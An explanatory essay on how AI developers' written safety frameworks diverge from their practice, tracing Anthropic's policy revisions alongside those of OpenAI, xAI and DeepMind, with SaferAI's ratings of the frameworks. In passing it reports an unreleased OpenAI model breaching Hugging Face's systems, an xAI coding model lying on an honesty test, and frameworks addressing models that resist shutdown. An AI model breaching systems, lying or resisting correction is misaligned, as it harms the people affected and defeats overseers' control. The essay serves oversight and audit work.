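# Why AI developers' written safety policies and their practice diverge, and how to check

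## Safety frameworks and the ways practice departs from them

A safety framework is a document in which a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) sets out how it will test its models for severe dangers and how it will respond to any it finds. These dangers include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or speeding up AI research so much that precautions fall behind. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

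METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable.

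The practice spread in May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024); four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each also agreed to name the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Under the commitments, publishing a plan was to count as proof of responsible conduct. In the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, the companies promised to develop their models responsibly and to "demonstrate how they have achieved this by publishing a safety framework".

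Most such risk management is still voluntary, as the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted, though California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act have begun to make parts of it legally required.

### What a framework contains

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by the end of 2025. Most are based on *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its protections. A typical example is OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not release such a model until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold needs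 safeguards even during development.

To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer tests it, usually during training, before release and afterwards. A careless test can make a model look weaker than it is, so seven of the twelve companies also say they will try to draw out its full ability. The *safeguards* that follow are measures to prevent harm: filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who gets access, monitoring, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

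Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 2026, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the safeguards are good enough, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. The decision needs approval from both the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the danger. All twelve companies in METR's comparison describe some form of oversight and provide for changing their frameworks later, but only eight state conditions under which they would halt development.

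Two other kinds of document report on what the company did. A *system card* is released with a model and describes the model's tests and safeguards. A *risk report*, which Anthropic now publishes every three to six months, assesses the danger from the company's models as a whole and explains the company's decisions.

Safety frameworks mix commitments with hopes and advice. A *commitment* is a statement that the developer will do a particular thing, always or under stated conditions. A reader who treats every statement in a framework as a commitment will find breaches that never happened. For example, Anthropic's current policy has a table with one column for the company's own plans and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the second column unilaterally. It also describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals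 and "not hard commitments".

### Paper compliance

A company can have all of this in writing and not follow it. *Paper compliance*, a problem much older than AI, means having the documents and records of a safety system without the practice they describe.

The standard sociological account of why policy and practice diverge comes from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Researchers kept finding that people in organisations broke rules and left decisions unimplemented, yet organisations went on producing more rules, offices and programmes. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations keep this formal structure, even though it does little to coordinate the work, because it earns them legitimacy. A hospital with the proper departments and procedures attracts support and can defend itself against a charge of negligence, whether or not the procedures cure anyone. But general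 rules fit particular patients badly, so enforcing them to the letter would get in the way of the work, and inspecting closely would expose the mismatch. Meyer and Rowan used the term *decoupling* for how managers respond, which is to keep the structure, let staff work out informally how to do the job, and inspect only for show.

They expected this gap between policy and practice mainly where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. A car, for example, is much easier for customers and governments to inspect than a high-school graduate is. Any customer can find out in an afternoon whether a frontier AI model writes good code, but nobody can find out that quickly whether it would hold up against a patient, skilled attempt to extract instructions for a weapon. If the theory applies, developers will tightly control what customers can see and control safety procedures more loosely. That is an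 extrapolation from schools and hospitals, and AI companies may turn out to be different.

There is evidence that businesses behave this way too. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American corporations faced pressure to show that they had control over their managers, and many adopted programmes to buy back their own shares. In *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac followed these programmes over six years and found that some firms bought the shares, while others left their plans more symbolic than substantive.

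This can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan thought that people in a decoupled organisation mostly act in good faith, and that their informal fixes keep it running. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinationals. They found that where firms responded locally, without coordination from the centre, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes deliberate and sometimes emerged without intent. An auditor who looks only for deceit will miss the unintended gaps.

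People can follow a policy without achieving its purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, called this a separation of means from ends, as distinct from a separation of policy from practice, and argued that it had become more common and more consequential. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) applies the idea to corporate social responsibility, arguing that researchers should move on from asking whether companies carry out their programmes to asking how the programmes affect society and the environment. Bromley and Powell expected organisations with this problem to become more complex internally, reform themselves perpetually and divert resources from their core goals. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, which is as consistent with learning about a new technology as with perpetual reform.

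Workplace safety researchers similarly contrast *work as imagined*, the picture that managers and rule-writers have of a job, with *work as done*. *Mind the Gap* (Shorrock, 2021) adds *work as prescribed* (the written procedure) and *work as disclosed* (what people tell others about the work). In AI development, a safety framework is work as prescribed, a system card or risk report is work as disclosed, and what a board member believes after reading them is work as imagined. Someone who checks the framework against the system card is therefore comparing a prescription with a disclosure, and still hasn't observed what the developer does in practice.

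### Four forms of gap

Suppose a developer's safety framework contains this commitment: "Before we release a model that reaches our biological threshold, an outside team will spend ten working days trying to defeat its misuse filter, and we will fix every serious weakness they find." This commitment can fail in four different ways.

The simplest departure is an *unkept commitment*, one that was in force but that the company did not carry out. For example, the company launches on the planned date even though the outside team has had only six days to test, less than the framework promised. To show this, an investigator needs to know which version of the framework applied on launch day, when the testers started and stopped, and when the model was released. A statement in the system card that outside experts had tested the filter would be true, but it would not show whether they had the promised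 time.

Now suppose that a month before the launch the company had published a new version of the framework without the ten-day requirement. The testers still get six days and the model is released on the same date, but the company has not broken a promise. This is a *withdrawn commitment*, one that the company removed or weakened before it had to be met. The testers' timesheets, which would have been decisive under the old version, no longer prove anything. The relevant evidence is the old text, the new text, the reasons the company gave for the change, and the date on which it learned that this model would reach the threshold. Even a complete set of this evidence shows only that the company dropped a promise when keeping it was about to become a burden, which may be damning but is not a breach.

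An *untestable commitment* is worded so that no outside observer could show that the company had broken it, even with access to more records. For example, a company that writes "We will arrange appropriate external testing where warranted" could count six days of testing as appropriate, or an afternoon. A reader can identify such a commitment from its wording alone, before the model exists, by asking what an outsider would have to find to prove a breach. If there is no answer, the commitment is untestable.

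In the last case, the company does everything its policy requires. The outside testers get their ten days, and engineers fix every serious weakness they report. But the testers work only in English and only through the chat window, while paying customers reach the model through a programming interface where the filter catches less. This is *ineffective compliance*, doing what the text says without achieving the safety it was meant to bring. The compliance records are all in order, so they cannot reveal the problem. The evidence has to come from how the filter performs in real use, such as attacks by other testers, cases of actual misuse, and a comparison of test conditions with those customers get.

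Only the first of these is paper compliance in the strict sense, and then only if the company's documents suggest that the full test took place. A developer with withdrawn or untestable commitments can keep an honest and complete set of records. This is why "did they break their policy?" is too narrow a question for anyone who wants to know about safety. It is also why the type of review matters. Anthropic's policy provides for a third party to check, about once a year, whether the company followed its main procedures, and Anthropic specifies that the review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A competent reviewer with those terms could catch the six-day test. The chat-window problem would be outside the job. (Anthropic's policy also provides for outside experts to comment on the reasoning in its risk reports, which comes closer, but it makes that review mandatory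 only in limited circumstances.)

### When the difference matters

The gap between a framework and a company's practice matters to outsiders because developers offer them frameworks as a reason for confidence, as the Seoul text shows. Investors now encounter these frameworks too. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. To conclude from a framework that the models are safe, a reader must also assume that the company follows it and that following it works, and the document supports neither assumption.

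Written safety policies have also diverged from practice in older industries. After an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, in 1974, the authorities began to require a *safety case*, a document meant to show that a hazardous plant was under control. Hudson, in *Safety Management and Safety Culture*, recalls that these documents usually went unused once written. Auditors of the period would count the fire extinguishers to see whether there were as many as the law required, so they checked only indirectly whether the site was safe. After the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, Lord Cullen's inquiry revived the safety case but required it to be a living document, tied to how people actually ran the site. Hudson adds that a good safety case is quite short, because a mass of detail can hide gaps and unwarranted assumptions. A long AI safety framework is therefore no better as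 evidence than a short one.

Some differences between text and practice are harmless or even beneficial, though. Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025), in *Decluttering Safety*, interviewed 18 people from across Australian construction about safety procedures that add nothing to safety. One interviewee described a firm that tracked its vehicles live but still made staff fill in the journey form that the tracking had replaced. A driver who skipped that form would have broken the rule without harming anyone. AI safeguards may become outdated faster than journey forms, and a developer that replaces the filter named in its framework with a better one has departed from the text to everyone's benefit.

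A developer can also do more than its written policy requires. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that safety and security measures could keep up. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy commits the company to delay in certain competitive situations, such as when it holds a clear lead with a highly capable model. The company is free to pause in other situations, but doing so goes beyond what it promised.

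A company that had cut a corner would also say that it had found a better way. Stricter rules do not solve this problem. *Issue opacity and sustainability standard effectiveness*, a study of voluntary environmental and social standards, concludes that rigid, compliance-minded rules work for problems that people understand but are counterproductive in complex, changing settings. Frontier AI is surely such a setting, which favors flexible wording, but flexible wording makes a commitment untestable. Anthropic's policy contains a reasonable compromise, which requires the company either to keep its practice in line with the safeguards it described in a risk report or to track and report noteworthy deviations. A departure deserves a good deal of credit if the company recorded it at the time, with a reason and a substitute that serves the same purpose, and much less if it came to light only when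 somebody asked.

Six features of frontier AI development may make the harmful kinds of gap between policy and practice more likely. Developers can amend their own policies, and they word many commitments vaguely. They release models fast, and they use models internally where outsiders cannot see. They mostly operate without a regulator that inspects them. They also have few frontline safety staff, who work where the hazard is and may stop the work. These are hypotheses, and a company could have all six features and still do what it wrote. Testing each one means checking whether it has led to an identifiable gap and, if so, which form the gap took.

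## Checking which version applied and who may change it

A frontier developer writes its own safety framework and can rewrite it at any time. If a promised safeguard will not be ready before the next model needs it, the company can hold the model back, break its promise, or publish a weaker framework that no longer includes the promise. Rewriting the framework is usually the easiest option. If a contract or statute required the safeguard, the company would have to persuade someone else to release it from that obligation.

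A company that discovers a flaw in its rule will also want to replace the rule before the next model arrives, so an honest correction looks much the same from outside. A suspicious date is therefore only a reason to look further.

### Building the timeline

To look further, an investigator can build a timeline, starting with every version of the framework and the date each took effect. The investigator then compares the full texts, sets the changes beside model releases and the company's statements about approaching thresholds, and finds out who approved each change and what reason they gave at the time.

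Comparing the full texts of a policy's versions is tedious but necessary, because the company's own summaries can omit changes. Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.1 on its public page of policy updates as two minor updates plus some smaller edits for style and clarity. The page omits another change, listed in the changelog inside the policy, to how the company uses internal feedback on its risk reports. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had promised that "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each report. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback" and no longer mentions separate reviewers. This change may well be harmless.

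Outsiders can keep their own copies too. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company policies, recorded in August 2026 that OpenAI had reorganised its safety page, which now featured newer posts in place of the April 2025 Preparedness Framework. The commitments did not change, but the document containing them became slightly harder to find.

### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic has the longest record, and it documents its changes well, so its policy is a good one to practise on.

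| In force from | Version | Notable changes | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 19, 2023 | 1.0 | First policy | |
| Oct 15, 2024 | 2.0 | Testing interval doubled to six months; AI research threshold added | Anthropic disclosed that it had missed the old interval |
| Mar 31, 2025 | 2.1 | AI research threshold split into two levels | |
| May 14, 2025 | 2.2 | More kinds of insider excluded from the security standard | The standard first applied to a model eight days later |
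| Feb 24, 2026 | 3.0 | Lower AI research threshold, "affirmative case" and implied pause dropped; risk reports and roadmap added | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had called the lower threshold hard to rule out |
| Apr 2, 2026 | 3.1 | AI research threshold redefined | |
| Apr 29, 2026 | 3.2 | Long-Term Benefit Trust may demand outside review | |
| May 26, 2026 | 3.3 | Threshold for novel weapons redefined | |
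| July 8, 2026 | 3.4 | AI research threshold redefined again | One week before the date at which the August risk report assessed the models |

Version 3.4 seems to be the current text. When Zinner checked Anthropic's policy page in mid-November 2026, its latest dated entry was the August risk report.

The 2024 revision followed some small breaches that Anthropic itself disclosed. It had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and one set could not establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of this had added meaningful risk, which is plausible for the three-day delay. But it mostly responded to these shortfalls by changing the policy. The new version lengthened the interval between tests and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates.

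The change of May 2025 is harder to judge. Anthropic's policy required a security standard called ASL-3, meant to prevent theft of a model's weights, for models above certain thresholds. The standard had never covered "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees under a foreign government's control. Version 2.2 also excluded all other sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. It took effect on May 14, and on May 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied the standard for the first time.

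Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger it was guarding against involves large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in October 2024, when version 2.0 specified which attackers the standard covered, and it chose a different set of attackers then. On the public evidence, Anthropic withdrew a commitment and gave a plausible reason, but the timing was awkward. An auditor should ask for an internal assessment from before May 14 of whether the company could meet the old standard, which would settle the matter.

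### The dropped threshold and the dropped pause

Version 3.0 made the largest changes. Under version 2.2, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic would cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. The company would then have to produce an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgment than it would like.

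Version 3.0, which took effect two weeks later, omitted that threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic also dropped the requirement for an affirmative case, although it recommends that the industry as a whole produce a "strong argument" for safety at the remaining threshold. GovAI noted that the company also removed language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

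Anthropic partly acknowledged that it changed the rule because the rule was about to apply. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", where it expected some safeguards to be impossible for one company to achieve. The February 10 statement can hardly have prompted the rewrite, which was so large that it must have been under way already, but Anthropic had reported the same difficulty with its previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic still did some of the work. Along with the February 10 statement, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covers part of what an affirmative case would. By its own account, Anthropic withdrew the commitment, so this was not a breach.

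Anthropic changed the wording of the surviving threshold in April and again in July. The April wording specified that the threshold meant doubling the overall pace at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. The July wording added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research enormously but other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress level. It took effect a week before July 15, the date at which the August risk report assessed the company's models. In that report Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR worked out from the unredacted version that the company's own figures implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold,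 though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that view. Because the estimate is so close to two, the exact definition could change the result, so an auditor should also apply the April wording to the same data.

On November 2, Anthropic then warned prospective investors that it might be about to meet the threshold and, as Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) reported, that it might rewrite the policy. Eight days later it declared the threshold met under the existing text, based on what it expected from future models. This counts in its favour, because a company set on avoiding the threshold could have redefined it a third time.

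Some redefinitions don't clearly weaken or strengthen a policy. Until May 2026, the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" a well-supported team make something far worse than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, the AI must be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, which is a higher bar, but the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19, which is a lower one. The blogger thezvi observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the definitions have gone from simple statements to more specific ones. Specific wording is easier to test, but the extra detail can contain an exemption.

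### What Anthropic added, and who approved it

Version 3.0 also added requirements for Anthropic to publish risk reports, which cover some models that it uses only internally, and to keep a public roadmap of safety goals and report on whether it meets them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of old goals, so anyone can check the reported results against it. One goal was to build, by January 1, 2027, an in-house method of finding ways around Anthropic's weapons filters that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty together. Anthropic did its own grading and marked the goal complete in October 2026.

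The third addition was outside review of the risk reports, which is compulsory whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it. Without a request, Anthropic must arrange a review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the company has removed so much from the public version that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the AI research threshold. It is unclear whether any existing model meets that definition, because the November declaration rests on future models, and a day earlier Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had crossed the threshold. METR has nevertheless reviewed parts of the February and August reports. In the first review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately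 supported its claim that the risk was very low.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust must approve the choice of outside reviewers, but it cannot veto changes to the text. The two people who propose changes also decide whether the company's safeguards are adequate, so the board is the only real check. An investigator with access should read what the board received before each vote and see whether anyone told it that a model was close to the threshold being changed.

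### Revisions at other companies

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing a "high risk" one if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The old and new levels aren't directly comparable, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do before safeguards are applied. OpenAI more clearly weakened the framework by no longer treating manipulation as a danger to test for under it, leaving that risk to its terms of service and to monitoring after release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's comparison of the two texts, found the new one better organised but not "much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally did not state how sure it had to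 be that its safeguards worked.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for models that could be used to manipulate people on a large scale when it updated its Frontier Safety Framework from version 2.0 (February 2025) to version 3.0 (September 2025). The update also addressed models that might resist correction or shutdown, and extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities. Two leading developers moved in opposite directions on manipulation within half a year, which suggests that neither based its decision on the science alone.

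xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework in February 2025 that applied only to future models not yet in development. It promised a revised version within three months, which meant by May 10, and published one on August 20. The delay is an unkept commitment that anyone with a calendar could detect. The August text did contain firm numbers. One condition for release was that a model should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK, which is easy to check and not much to ask.

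OpenAI's next revision began in circumstances that ought to interest an auditor. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had "Critical" hacking abilities. Eleven days later it said that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* explained that models were now approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that dated mostly from 2023. (Another unreleased OpenAI model had also breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.)

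OpenAI's conduct over the same weeks was stricter than the timing suggests. It paused two weeks of training and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, still citing the April 2025 framework. The clause to look for in any later version is the one requiring safeguards while a Critical model is still in development. If that clause is gone, OpenAI will have withdrawn the commitment just after it first became relevant.

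### Clauses that depend on competitors

A company can also write exceptions into its policy from the start. Several frameworks allow the developer to lower its safeguards if its competitors lack them.

As GovAI recounts, Anthropic's original policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor were about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. A much broader footnote in version 2.0 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised in that case to press the US government to act. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a similar clause, with conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed and publicly admit that it was adjusting its requirements.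 It would also check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Google DeepMind has also written that its adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

Such clauses could bring standards down together without anyone breaking a promise. For example, a developer with hardly any safeguards might release a dangerous model. A second developer, with strong safeguards, could then invoke its clause and lower them to slightly above the first developer's level. A third, also with strong safeguards, could point to two competitors with weak ones and lower its own as well. The last two would each still be slightly more protective than a competitor and would have followed their own policies, but the least careful company would in effect have set the standard for all three. OpenAI's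 condition about overall risk should slow this down, but OpenAI makes that assessment itself.

Anthropic reversed its clause in version 3.0. The company now starts from lower safeguards and promises to raise them in certain circumstances. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match them, delaying as needed. If a single competitor has a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match that safeguard but will not necessarily delay.

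This reduces the danger of a downward spiral, since a competitor's carelessness no longer triggers a reduction. But Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a clear lead or if everyone in the industry is careful. Neither condition holds in a close race with one careless company, which is when a commitment to delay would matter most. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. An auditor therefore needs to ask what evidence the company gathered about its competitors, when, and who decided that it was strong enough.

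### Arguments for revising

Defenders of these revisions say that companies wrote the early rules with little idea of how they would work. Their argument has considerable merit. Anthropic found that rushing to test every three months left less time for careful tests. It also found that quick biology tests stopped being informative once models passed most of them, while slower laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. This is a good reason to replace a bad rule with a better one for the same purpose, such as a six-month testing interval instead of a three-month one. It is a weaker reason to turn a company's duty into advice for the industry, as happened with the duty to make a strong argument for safety.

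Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended abandoning the implied promise to pause. GovAI reports that he acknowledged this was the biggest change in the new policy. He and Anthropic argue that a lone pause would let less careful developers take the lead, that sufficient regulation looks unlikely, and that some of the strongest security measures are not currently possible. GovAI largely accepts this argument. It compares keeping the promise and pausing, keeping it and then using the escape clause, and dropping it openly with reasons. It prefers the last, partly because it had never thought a pause likely.

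That preference is reasonable if Anthropic was never going to keep the promise, but then the earlier text was misleading. GovAI makes this point, noting that many people had taken the pause commitment as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them. Other critics maintain that the commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. Any company could also use the argument for this preference to drop a promise it had come to dislike, so the test is whether the company really could not have kept the promise.

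Recent events suggest that companies can tolerate shorter delays. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reported that Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, in addition to the pause in releases that Eadicicco described. OpenAI has held back its largest training run. Neither case shows that a company could sustain an open-ended pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, still called pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, while arguing for a slower pace. But Anthropic could have replaced its old promise with a far more credible one, to delay for a limited time, say three months, when a named safeguard is not ready. It did not, though it may yet do so, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan.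 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a policy on the pace of development.

Perhaps the most interesting defence is that milder consequences should produce more honest declarations. If crossing a threshold means a very expensive safeguard or a halt, a company has a strong incentive to find that its model has not quite crossed it. Anthropic's record fits this. In February 2026 it ruled out the old threshold while admitting that this was hard to do with confidence, and in November it declared that the new one, which carried much milder consequences, had been met. However, the November declaration came in a securities filing, and misleading investors carries legal penalties, so the milder consequences may not be the only reason for it. OpenAI is a counterexample, because it declared Astra Critical while the demanding 2025 text was still in force. With one case on each side,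 the incentive argument is plausible but unproven.

GovAI also worries that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, could withdraw the same commitments without adopting the risk reports and the roadmap. A reader can check whether a company that cites Anthropic's example has also taken on these new duties.

### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law does not stop a developer from weakening its framework, and it sets no standard for the justification.

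The duty applies to the framework that a company publishes to comply with the law, which may not be its best-known one. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, and its Responsible Scaling Policy states that the company will meet further regulatory requirements through separate documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) that applies relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to its duties in California and the European Union. If a company weakens a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy, it may not have to explain the change under California law. An auditor therefore needs a timeline for each document, and should check whether a promise dropped from the voluntary policy was ever in the legal one.

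## Testing whether a safeguard commitment can be broken

California requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, but a company can follow a vague framework without doing anything in particular. Suppose it promises "appropriate" safeguards and never defines the word. If a committee judges the existing safeguards appropriate and records the decision, the company has complied on paper without breaking its promise. An auditor who reads the committee's minutes learns almost nothing about the safeguards, because the minutes would look the same if the safeguards were poor.

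### Five parts of a breakable commitment

A commitment that a company can visibly break has five parts: a trigger, an action, a responsible person, a deadline and evidence. The table below checks two clauses from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, for these parts. In the stronger clause, OpenAI promises that material changes to the framework will be "documented in a changelog and published within 30 days of the update". In the weaker one, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts in relevant domains".

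| Part | What to ask | Changelog clause | Outside experts clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What brings the duty into force? | A material update to the framework | Nothing |
| Action | What must the company do? | Publish the changes and the reasons for them | Ask for input, if it chooses |
| Responsible person | Who must see that it happens? | OpenAI's legal department, which oversees updates | Nobody |
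| Deadline | By when? | 30 days after the update | None |
| Evidence | What would a breach look like? | A changed text with no published explanation | Nothing would count |

The changelog clause is flawed because OpenAI decides which updates are material and the clause names a department rather than a person. But anyone who saved the old text can compare it with the new one and check whether an explanation appeared within thirty days. OpenAI deserves little credit for this precision, since California law sets the same deadline.

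OpenAI could honour the other clause without consulting anybody. In practice it does consult people. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), British and US government testers had early access to that model, but the clause does not guarantee them access to the next one.

The trigger is the most important of the five parts, because without it nobody can tell when the duty began. A trigger can be unclear even when the clause includes a precise number. xAI's rule was that a model should lie less than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week after publishing it, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher, who writes for a newsletter of the Midas Project, a group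 that monitors AI companies' promises, objects that losing control of a model is arguably a bigger danger when it acts on its own, as coding models do. The rule left room to argue about which models it covered, but the number let outsiders see the problem at once, and xAI had to give a reason. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, perhaps because the rule had made xAI more careful, or perhaps because xAI had learned to target the test.

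### SaferAI's scores

Few frameworks would do well on a test like this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, assessed the twelve companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit. They took 65 criteria from a risk management model based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave more weight to those they considered more important. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

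The researchers scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. A framework got 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledged it, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, and 50% for a reasonably detailed one with important gaps. It got 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps, 90% for comprehensive detail, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. "We may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria, another scored governance, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency. The researchers published their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

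Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median was 18%.

The researchers also calculated that a company would score 51%, nearly three times the median, if it copied the best existing answer to every criterion. Some company has already published each of those answers, so the others can't easily argue that such wording is impossible. They could argue that some of those commitments were easy to make, because on 24 of the 65 criteria the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such companies may be under less pressure to carry out what they write.

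Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". It could leave the system running through a disaster without breaking that sentence. (In places xAI's earlier draft had "would" where the final text has "may".)

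The frameworks are also weak on *risk tolerance*, the most risk a company will accept. A full statement would combine how bad a harm is with how likely it is, and none of the twelve companies gave both. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The company promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but a reader cannot tell whether that allows a chance of one in a hundred or only one in a million. No company scored even 25% on defining its tolerance. Nor did any company set a measurable standard for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

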